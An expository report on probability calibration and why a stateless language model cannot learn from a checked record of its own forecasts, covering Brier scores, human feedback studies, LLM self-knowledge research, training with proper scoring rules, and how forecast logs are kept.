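# Why a language model lacks a checked record of its own forecasts, and what memory would have to supply

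## How forecasters learn from a record, and where a language model's record breaks off

A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim about the future, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a company misses a debt payment this year. Meteorologists, doctors and intelligence analysts make such forecasts, and people now also ask large language models for them. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation; chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on one. An assistant asked how likely a bill is to become law will usually give a percentage. People ordinarily judge whether to trust a human forecaster's percentages by going back over old forecasts and counting how many came true, but a language model on its own has no record of its old forecasts to check.

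### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time. The most common fault is overconfidence, where events called 90% likely happen, for example, only 70% of the time. A single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will find that events they call 70% likely fail to happen three times in ten.

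A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

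The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. The score for one forecast is (f − d)², where f is the stated probability and d is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average over all the forecasts, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of five bills, and four of them pass. The penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each bill that passed and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for the one that failed. These add up to 0.80, an average of 0.16 per bill. The average would have been 0.20 if the forecaster had said 100% every time, and 0.25 if the forecaster had said 50% every time. The best single forecast to use for all five bills is 80%, the share that passed.

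### The loop

When forecasters improve their calibration by experience, they go round something like this:

1. State a probability.
2. Keep it, unaltered.
3. Learn the outcome.
4. Score the forecast against the outcome.
5. Adjust later probabilities.

The last step needs many rounds of the first four. A single failed 80% forecast gives a forecaster almost no reason to change anything, but if only 60 of 100 such forecasts have come true, the forecaster has good reason to say something nearer 60% the next time an event feels 80% likely. So the loop depends on a store of past forecasts. That store is worth little unless the forecasts stay as they were before the outcome, and something other than the forecaster resolves them (decides, once the facts are known, whether the event happened) and scores them. This report calls a store that meets these conditions a checked record.

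### One forecast, followed through a chat

Training a language model means setting billions of numbers, its weights. The developer then freezes the weights and serves the same frozen copy to everyone. To answer a question, the model reads its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment: the user's message, the conversation so far, and whatever instructions or documents the surrounding software has put there. From the weights and the context it computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The software picks a fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. In symbols, with θ for the weights, the answer is a draw from

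P_θ(answer | context)

and nothing else enters into it. When the answer is complete the weights are exactly as they were before. A model that works this way is stateless: its output depends only on its fixed weights and the text in front of it, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, has a section headed "LLMs are Memory-less Functions", and it assigns the management of state to what engineers call the harness, the ordinary computer code that wraps around the model, assembles its prompts and calls its tools.

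A chat assistant can refer back to something said ten minutes ago, even though the model hasn't stored it, because the software sends the model the earlier conversation again with each new message.

Suppose a user asks an assistant on 10 January whether a housing bill will pass by 31 March. The assistant searches the news, finds that the bill has a sponsor, that the legislative calendar is crowded and that the committee chair is friendly to the bill, and answers 70%. Statelessness doesn't hinder this first step.

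The model can refer back to its 70% forecast for as long as the conversation lasts, because the figure stays in the transcript. After the user closes the window, a copy may well survive in the user's chat history or on the company's servers, but it has no effect on the model until a person or program puts it into a context. If the user starts a new conversation the next morning without it, the same model might give the bill 60%, with nothing in its context to show that the figure had changed.

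By 31 March the bill has failed, eleven weeks after the January conversation containing the forecast ended. In April a second user asks about the bill, and the assistant runs a search that brings a report of the failure into its context. The forecast is not in that context, so the assistant cannot compute the score, (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49, even though the arithmetic is simple.

If someone asked the model in April what probability it would have given in January, it would produce a new guess. Its context would contain the result, or at least a different selection of news, so there is no reason to expect 70% again.

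The more promising repair is for the first user to reopen the January conversation and type in what happened. The forecast and the outcome are then in the same context, so the model can calculate the score of 0.49 and sensibly explain that it made too much of the friendly committee chair. For this one forecast, learning the outcome and scoring it have both succeeded. Adjustment still fails, because one miss at 70% is very weak evidence of overconfidence and because the next conversation, about some other bill, starts from the same weights without this exchange in its context.

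Retraining does not close the gap by itself. Developers train new models on newer text, which will include reports that the housing bill failed, but not alongside the 70% forecast that an earlier model gave in a private chat. A new model can learn from such text that this bill failed, and perhaps that similar bills usually fail, but not that 70% forecasts from a model like itself come true only half the time, because the text never pairs the forecasts with the results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) identifies history as the missing piece when researchers extend the idea of calibration from forecasters to language models.

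### Four things that go by the name of memory

Companies advertise assistants with memory, and researchers build agents with memory. Whether this memory solves the problem depends on what it holds.

"Memory" sometimes means only the model's context. If a long conversation contained two hundred resolved forecasts, a model with a large enough context could read them all and would have a record to use. Ordinary conversations contain no such record, and the context is lost when the conversation ends.

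Sometimes memory means notes on one open question. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that replays settled events from the prediction market Polymarket as a series of dates. On each date the model starts afresh, searches only the news published by then, and gives its probabilities. In one version it also receives a "belief notebook" that it wrote on the previous date, with its assessment so far, the evidence for it and the questions still open. Across 230 test events, the notebook cut the cost of research by a median of 24%, presumably because the model did not have to find everything again. The Brier score improved for only 6 of the 12 models. The environment never shows the model the outcome, so the notebooks contain no resolved forecasts. They can help a model follow a story, but they can't show it whether events it gives a 70% chance happen about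 70% of the time.

In consumer products, memory mostly means saved facts about the user, such as that she is a lawyer, lives in Ohio and wants short answers. The software stores these facts outside the model's weights and inserts them into later conversations. This is persistent memory, so the software needed to carry a forecast into a later conversation already exists. Such a memory might even save, by accident, that the user asked about a housing bill and got the answer 70%, but one forecast with no outcome attached falls far short of a record.

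The loop requires a scored record across questions, listing each forecast with its date, outcome and score. The record must contain enough forecasts to support a count such as "of 140 forecasts near 70%, 81 came true" (a made-up example, equal to 58%). Such a count is evidence about calibration, which is a property of a set of forecasts. Of the things called memory, only a scored record stores such a set with its outcomes.

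### What a record has done for human forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual evidence that people benefit a lot from having a record of their forecasts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable". Conditions for learning from a record are nearly ideal in this work. Forecasters state a chance of rain day after day, the event has a sharp definition (in American practice, at least a hundredth of an inch), and they can check the result in a gauge almost at once.

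The comparison can't show that feedback made these forecasters good, because weather forecasters also have scientific training, years of practice and a good theory of their subject. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), a survey answered by 689 forecasters of the US National Weather Service, mentions in a footnote that forecast offices routinely received "objective" probabilities as guidance, which may account for some of the calibration. A record of official forecasts may also differ slightly from what the forecasters believed. About half of the respondents said that their impression of how the public understood rain probabilities affected the forecasts they gave. Some moved their numbers towards a plain yes or no, others towards the long-run average for the place and season.

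Field studies come a little closer to showing cause and effect. Onkal and Muradoglu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, cite two, from 1984 and 1985, in which calibration feedback helped working weather forecasters. Calibration feedback compares forecasters' stated probabilities with how often the events happened over many questions, while outcome feedback is only how each question turned out. The 1984 study, which Murphy (1985) summarised in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, compared the first and second years of an experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. In the second year, the forecasters had another year's experience as well as the feedback.

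Laboratory experiments can separate these. The most intensive is in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980). Subjects answered 200 general knowledge questions in each of eleven sessions. Each question had two possible answers, and subjects gave the probability that they were right, which is not strictly a forecast. After each session, every subject received a personal calibration graph and a set of scores, and discussed them with an experimenter for five or ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with only three sessions, showed the same pattern.

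Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared outcome feedback with calibration feedback, this time using real forecasts of football games. Subjects made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the second, third and fourth. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to set probabilities too high. The improvement again came in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Two other groups received different statistical summaries, one of them about discrimination, and did about as well as the group that received only outcome feedback.

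Outcome feedback is enough to compute calibration. The football forecasters who got only the results could have sorted their forecasts by probability and counted how many came true. Apparently they did not, or not well enough to noticeably improve. So the tally itself seems to help, and it can be fairly small. The jump came after 200 answers in the earlier experiment and after 110 forecasts in the later one. The reopened January chat supplies only outcome feedback, the weaker kind, and only on a single bill.

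It is unclear what people learn from seeing a record of their forecasts. Stone and Opel had 84 students look at slides of artworks and give the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Between two sets of 100 slides, one group saw their own calibration graphs and got a few minutes of advice, one heard a lecture on art history, and one did an unrelated task. On the hard slides, the group that saw their graphs cut their overconfidence (average confidence minus the percentage correct) from 18.8 points to 10.6, while the group with the unrelated task went from 18.8 to 16.8. But on the easy slides, the students who saw their graphs went from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident. They seem to have learned to shift all their estimates towards the middle, roughly as the experimenters had advised, rather than what 80% means. Their gain over the other groups on the broader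 calibration index, which counts errors in both directions, was not statistically significant. The art history lecture improved students' knowledge without fixing their calibration. It raised the share of correct answers on hard slides from 57% to 71% and made the students more overconfident on the easy ones.

The difference between useless outcomes and useful tallies is also less clear than the football experiment suggests. In the stock-price study, 68 students in Ankara gave weekly probabilities for the price changes of 34 companies over four weeks, and calibration improved in all three feedback groups. Even in the group that saw only the closing prices, the median calibration error fell from 0.061 to 0.035. Most of that drop can be explained by the last week being easier to forecast than the first, since an imaginary forecaster who learned nothing and spread the probability equally over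 the six possible price ranges every week would have gone from 0.079 to 0.057. For students who also received their calibration figures, the error fell from 0.078 to 0.029, which is more than the easier week can explain, but so did the error of students who got no calibration figures and only saw each result written next to their own forecast. Seeing the forecast and the result on the same sheet of paper may account for a good part of the improvement.

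*Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) offers better evidence for giving forecasters only the outcomes. Its subjects tended to forecast inflation too high. Telling them the actual figures reduced both that error and their overconfidence, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. The feedback may have worked because the errors mostly ran in one direction on one quantity, so a few results were enough to reveal the habit. It is much harder to tell what went wrong from a miss on a yes-or-no question.

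Feedback does not always improve calibration. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments with 610 and 871 people, many times the numbers in the older studies. Martin and Mandel scored people's judgments with a rule designed to be easy to understand, gave them the results, and compared them with a control group and a group that got outcomes only. They note that the training methods with a good history usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced facilitator, and they wanted a method that could work without one. The older successes did involve close instruction. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sat down with each subject, and Stone and Opel had theirs repeat the advice back. Instruction can also help when there is very little record behind it. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training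 for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, found that under half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students, who each made 52 football forecasts over eleven weeks. Some of the improvement usually attributed to the record was therefore probably due to the person who explained it.

The evidence has other weak points. *Training for calibration* reports results for only 24 trained people. *Developing expert political judgment*, a study of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, criticizes earlier work for relying on students with little reason to care, one-off tasks, and training as short as ten or fifteen minutes. It includes the football and art history experiments among its examples of such short training.

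A summary of people's own past probabilities and outcomes, with some help in reading it, can reduce their overconfidence fairly quickly on further questions of the same sort. I would not claim more than that about cause from the combined evidence.

The qualifier "of the same sort" is needed because when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested their trained subjects on other probability tasks, the improvement carried over modestly to several and not at all to two.

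## Whether self-knowledge or training can replace a record

A record helps people, but a language model may not need one. The model might be able to judge its own reliability without one. Or its developer might already have scored thousands of its forecasts during training and adjusted its weights to reflect the results. Both ideas have some experimental support.

### Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

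According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated when judging their own answers, and that some models could learn to predict whether they knew the answer to a question.

Later tests have found models less well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how sure they were of their answers to several sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions, so subtracting nine points from every confidence rating would not have fixed the problem.

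Figures like these don't show whether a model has inside information about itself. It may judge its own answers fairly well just because it can tell hard questions from easy ones, which any other capable model could also do. To separate the two possibilities, Xiao and colleagues had models predict each other's mistakes as well as their own.

Xiao and colleagues collected answers from models in five families, with 3 to 72 billion weights. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. They also ran a smaller test on Spider, where the task is to turn a question into a database query. A separate model with the answer key marked each response right or wrong, which produced a history for each model of about 10,000 marked answers for training and 3,500 for testing. They then trained models further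 on these histories to predict whether a particular model would be right.

In one comparison, two models of similar size saw only the MMLU questions and predicted which ones Llama3-70B would get right. Llama3-70B, trained on its own history, was correct 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model trained on the same history.

Those two percentages are a weak test by themselves. Llama3-70B gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always expected a right answer would do about as well. A better measure is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On Llama's answers, Llama scored 0.747 and Qwen scored 0.753. On Qwen's answers, Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama scored 0.732, so only Qwen had a small advantage in predicting itself. When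 the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen did better than Llama at judging Llama's own work, by 84.4% to 80.7%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter.

The extra training might have masked some existing self-knowledge. A further test used five smaller models without that training and had each one judge its own answers and those of every other model. Qwen3-8B was the best judge overall, but it did worse on its own answers than on any other model's. No model judged Mistral-7B's answers worse than Mistral-7B itself did.

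The histories made much more difference. Llama3-70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.200 when it estimated the probability that its own answers were right. The ECE is the average gap between the estimated probabilities and the share of answers that were right, measured within groups of similar probabilities and weighted by group size. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on the pooled histories of eight models, had an ECE of 0.025 on the same answers. Pooling also helped a little, making the predictor about two percentage points more accurate than eight separate predictors each trained on one model's history.

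The pooled predictor worked on models whose histories it had never seen, but it did less well on new kinds of question. After training on MMLU, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.105. Xiao and colleagues lowered the error to 0.031 by fitting a correction to 5% of the TriviaQA data. Having a history that covers the right kind of question therefore seems to matter more than whose history it is.

They also tried putting history into the context instead of the weights, by showing the predictor the five most similar past questions with their answers and marks. With these examples, Qwen3-32B was 2.6 percentage points more accurate at judging another model's answers, and its ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. The examples did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

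These are exam questions, not forecasts, and the models are old. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reached a similar conclusion with 20 models, some much newer, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, yes or no, and compared the models in pairs. If models know their own strengths, then when two disagree, the one that said yes should tend to do better on that question. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the averages included 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.072 for one set of mathematics problems. On most benchmarks, even this small effect disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy.

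That set of mathematics problems was the exception because models trained to reason at length had often solved a problem before saying whether they could. That works for mathematics, but a forecaster can't do the same, because no amount of reasoning in January will show how a vote will go in March.

Moran and Whiting also found that the average opinion of all the models usually predicted whether a given model would be right better than that model's own opinion did, even when they asked that model 20 times. The study's main weakness is its yes-or-no format. A model that was 55% sure and one that was 95% sure would both say yes, so the study may have missed some finer self-knowledge.

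### The case for inside knowledge

Other experiments do find that models have information about themselves that other models lack. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behaviour, and did so better than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

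Apparent self-knowledge in models may have simpler explanations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the argument that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and nothing is more similar to a model than itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a different experiment, in which models accurately reported preferences that researchers had trained into them. It raises the possibility that the training stored a fact about the preferences, which the models then retrieved without observing how they were deciding. Van Duijn and colleagues call the results on privileged access mixed.

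How this dispute is resolved may not matter much for forecasting, because the positive results are mostly about predicting what a model will do, while calibration depends on whether its forecasts are right. A model could predict perfectly that it will give the housing bill 70% and still not know how often its 70% forecasts come true.

The same gap appears in work that trains models to report their uncertainty honestly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a model for stating a confidence that matches how far its answers agree when it answers the same question many times. A reader can use that confidence to judge how consistent the model is, but a model that predicts the bill's passage in 19 runs out of 20 may be making the same mistake 19 times. Liu and colleagues also add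 a smaller reward for matching the facts, which requires an answer key.

Self-reports can still hold useful information. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate their effort, their ability and several other things from 1 to 10. Effort or ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The best rating beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, depending on the group of models and tasks. But an effort rating of 7 out of 10 is not a probability, and working out what it implies about the chance of success requires outcomes to compare it with. Averaging all the ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone, while combining them with a formula fitted to tasks with known results predicted it better.

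### How training rewards a good probability

Training is a stronger candidate than self-knowledge to replace a record, because it can use real outcomes. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does nothing for calibration. As Moran and Whiting point out, admitting doubt then earns no more than a confident mistake, so a model has nothing to lose by bluffing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy by Damani and colleagues, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

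c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% earns −0.04. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Doubt*, train models on factual questions with a logarithmic score instead, and report better calibration that extends to tasks outside the training.

With a forecast the probability is itself the answer, so the score can be the whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, go through these steps:

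1. Take a question about an event that has already resolved, choose a date before the outcome, and collect news published up to that date.
2. Have the model read the question and the news, reason, and finish with a probability. Repeat this eight times.
3. Have a separate program, which never sees the forecasts, determine the outcome from later news.
4. Score each of the eight forecasts.
5. Subtract the average of the eight scores from each one.
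6. Adjust the weights so that the texts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose four runs on the failed housing bill forecast a 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance that it passes. With the Brier score as a penalty, the rewards are −0.36, −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81, and the average is −0.575. The 60% run is 0.215 above average and the 90% run is 0.235 below it, so the update makes the reasoning that led to the lower figure more likely. When a bill passes, the update makes reasoning that led to higher figures more likely. Over thousands of questions, these updates should balance where the model's probabilities match how often the events happen.

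This works because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is smallest when p = q. For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

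Other scoring rules that look just as sensible can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, then for an event with a 70% chance of happening, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) criticizes two earlier training methods because their rewards are not proper, including one based on an absolute difference. A model trained with such a reward does not necessarily have an incentive to be well calibrated.

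Even a proper rule can fail if the training algorithm rescales its scores. GRPO, a popular algorithm, subtracts the group's average score and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one run forecasts 80% while another forecasts 90%. The 90% run scores 0.03 better if the event happens and 0.17 worse if it doesn't. On average it scores worse, since 0.8 × 0.03 is less than 0.2 × 0.17. But after the division, the gain and the loss count equally. The 90% run scores better four times out of five, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

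*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identified this fault when it found that models trained with GRPO on chance events became highly overconfident, while two other algorithms with the same reward produced well-calibrated models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found the same fault in real forecasts. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some of the model's reasoning turned into gibberish, which needed separate safeguards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. In its experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed the accuracy of the model's top choice, so a developer who checked only accuracy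 would have missed the problem.

### How well it works

This training clearly improves forecasts when done properly. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 5,120 automatically generated questions and tested it on questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The table shows its results next to those of the two studies mentioned above, by overlapping teams. Lower is better in the last two columns.

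| Study | Model | Test questions | Brier score, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215, 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Turtel and colleagues, on scoring rules | GPT-OSS-120B (log score as reward) | 965 from news events | 0.186, 0.165 | 0.110, 0.043 |

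The Polymarket result combines seven forecasts per question, which accounts for some of the gain. The market's prices still did much better, with a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043. On the questions from news events, 28.5% of the events happened, and a forecaster who gave that figure every time would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model was not much better than that.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues also took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model. On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score improved slightly to 0.239, but the ECE worsened to 0.229. Taking the median does not correct overconfidence that all seven forecasts share. The trained model also beat an untrained one with seven times as many weights.

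The choice of scoring rule also has some effect. Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules, which in theory all have the same best answer. After training, ECE ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic score to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. They ran the full comparison only once per rule, on one model and one set of questions, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

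In these three studies the researchers supplied the news, but Ye and colleagues had their model search for it. They trained the model on 1,028 events at several dates before each outcome. After training, its Brier score on 230 later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than in those studies because this version of the Brier score adds up the errors over all the possible outcomes. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771.

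They then tested where the improvement came from by giving the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model scored about 0.06 better, while using the articles it had found improved a given model's score by less than 0.02. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is what someone would hope to learn from a record. The trained model was still 0.035 better with no articles, which may be because it learned roughly how often such events happen.

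Training can improve a model's calibration, and it did so considerably on these questions. A developer with thousands of resolved questions can improve a model's forecasts without waiting for it to build up a record after deployment.

### What the trained model lacks

Training normally stops when the developer releases the model with its weights frozen, so the model doesn't learn from the results of its later forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues note that they trained on past events and did not evaluate feedback after deployment.

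Developers could keep training a model on its forecasts as they resolve. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. At 20:00 a model forecasts a batch of events due to resolve the next day, and the software stores each forecast with the searches behind it. At 20:30 the next evening the software looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the weights. Questions without a clear outcome go unscored. Han and colleagues report that accuracy, probability scores and calibration all improved over successive rounds for three openly available models.

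FutureWorld shows that a model's weights can be updated, but it still relies on a checked record, made up of its stored forecasts and outcomes. The software uses this record to change the weights rather than add to the context. Only someone who controls the weights can use the record this way, and the daily schedule suits questions that resolve by the next day much better than one about a bill with eleven weeks to run.

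Training also leaves no record that a user can inspect. After the update, the effect of a failed 70% forecast is spread over a huge number of weights and mixed with the effects of every other question. The developer may have kept the logs, but a user can't tell from the weights how many of the model's 70% forecasts came true. If the next forecast is 62%, nobody can tell from the model alone whether it corrects for past overconfidence about bills or reflects some peculiarity of the training data.

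Training also fits a model's forecasting to the questions in the training set. Developers have to guard against the crudest form of this, which is memorizing the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each Polymarket question only once, because repetition led to severe overfitting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that with enough repetition forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping training early.

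A subtler mismatch can arise when a model works under different conditions from those it was trained in. Ye and colleagues tested OpenForecaster, a rival training method that supplies the model with fixed articles. When the trained model had to search for itself, it searched less than the untrained model. Its Brier score was worse on one of the two benchmarks, 0.765 against 0.731, and better on the other. The type of question may matter as well. The model in *Future-as-Label* had an ECE of 0.060 on new questions generated in the same way as its training set and 0.104 on Metaculus questions. However, the Metaculus set was smaller, which by itself tends to raise the measured error.

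### When a forecaster cannot do without outcomes

Training can replace a record of forecasts only if the world keeps behaving as it did in the training data.

A forecaster that sees the same input every day and never learns what happened on earlier days will give an event the same probability p each day. If its forecasts vary randomly, p is their average. The gap between the forecast and the event's frequency is 1 − p if the event happens every day and p if it never happens. These two gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

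No choice of forecast avoids this problem. A forecaster who says 90% is off by 0.1 in the first world and 0.9 in the second, and one who says 50% is off by 0.5 in both. Varying the input doesn't help either if it would look the same in both worlds. The forecasts would change from day to day, but their average would be the same in both worlds, so the two gaps would still add up to 1.

A forecaster who sees the outcomes can easily avoid this. One old rule is to add one to the number of days the event has happened, add two to the total number of days, and divide the first sum by the second. After ten days this gives 92% if the event has happened every day and 8% if it never has. The rule fails on some sequences of events, but other algorithms guarantee long-run calibration for any sequence, and they also rely on past outcomes.

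Real events are seldom this extreme, but milder cases are common. Suppose that during the training period, bills with a friendly committee chair passed 70% of the time, and a model learned to forecast 70% for them. As long as that rate holds, the model will remain calibrated on such bills even if it never receives another result. Then an election changes the legislature, and only 40% of them pass. If the articles about each bill read much as they did before, the model will keep forecasting 70%. By the formula above, its expected Brier score is now 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50% every time. Someone with a record would see that 20 of the next 50 bills passed, when the model's forecasts implied 35.

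A model that can search the news may learn that bills have been failing lately and lower its forecast. This is no exception to the argument, because the model is still getting past outcomes, only from the news. The articles it finds may not be a fair sample, and they will not show which of the failed bills the model itself had put at 70%.

Some subjects are stable enough that training can do much of what a record would. In one test, Michael and colleagues had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and state the chance that the guess was right to within a certain number of years. They checked the answers against official American life tables, which are public and change slowly. The five reasoning models, with no record of earlier guesses, gave an average probability of 53.5% when the true average was 54.2%. The six ordinary chat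 models were overconfident even on this stable subject, averaging 66.5% when the true average was 52.8%.

Politics, markets and technology offer no such assurance. Trained forecasters also tend to be tested on the period soon after their training data ends. Ye and colleagues trained on forecast dates up to the end of February 2026 and tested on the next three months. Their results are encouraging for those months but don't show how well the model would forecast a year later. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration under distribution shift, when the relation between evidence and outcomes changes, among the field's unsolved problems.

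Even if the world stayed stable, people relying on a model would need to see outcomes to know that it had. A calibrated model and one that has drifted can both give a bill a 70% chance of passing, with equally sensible reasons, and people can tell the models apart only by checking the results of many such bills.

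## Logging forecasts and resolving them

To check a model on many bills, someone has to write down each forecast before the outcome and later find out what happened. Even organisations that take forecasting seriously lose much of this data. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, invites its staff to attach predictions to the grants they recommend. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of those true or false and set aside 115 as impossible or too laborious to judge. The other 487 were overdue for judgement. A further 57 predictions had no end date.

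### What an entry must hold

Xu and colleagues define a forecast of a yes-or-no event as

P(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ

where Z is 1 if the event happens, t is the time of the forecast, τ is the date of resolution, and I_t is the information available before t. A log entry needs all of these.

The record of a forecast starts with the exact question. "Will the housing bill pass?" is too vague, because a bill can pass a committee, one chamber or both, and may then need a signature. Metaculus asks its question writers to imagine putting the question to a clairvoyant. If someone who could see the future still couldn't give a definite answer, as with "Will the US decline as a world power?", the question needs rewriting.

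In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models write questions and gave them some further practical rules. A question needs a start date as well as a deadline, so that earlier events don't count, and times need a time zone. The source that will settle the question must be certain to exist by the deadline, which rules out a consultancy report that might never appear. If a term is hard to define, the question can use a narrower event instead. For example, people can agree more easily on whether one country fired more than ten missiles at another within 24 hours than on whether the two went to war.

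The entry also needs the probability and the exact time of the forecast, to prove that the forecast came before the outcome. It should include full copies of the evidence, because websites update pages without changing the date. With these copies, someone can later tell whether the model misjudged good evidence or relied on a false report.

The formula doesn't specify who is forecasting, and a language model's name alone isn't enough to identify the forecaster. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, compares two harnesses using the same models, prompts and questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in its own developer's harness, on a scale like the Brier score, and cost about four times as much per forecast. Claude Opus 4.8, at a similar setting, showed no significant change. FutureSearch considers a lasting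 gap of 0.01 substantial, so a log that listed only "GPT-5.5" could mix two noticeably different forecasters. Each entry should therefore record the model version, full prompt, tools and harness, along with any method used to combine answers, such as taking the median of seven. Published research often omits such details. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which didn't report the harness.

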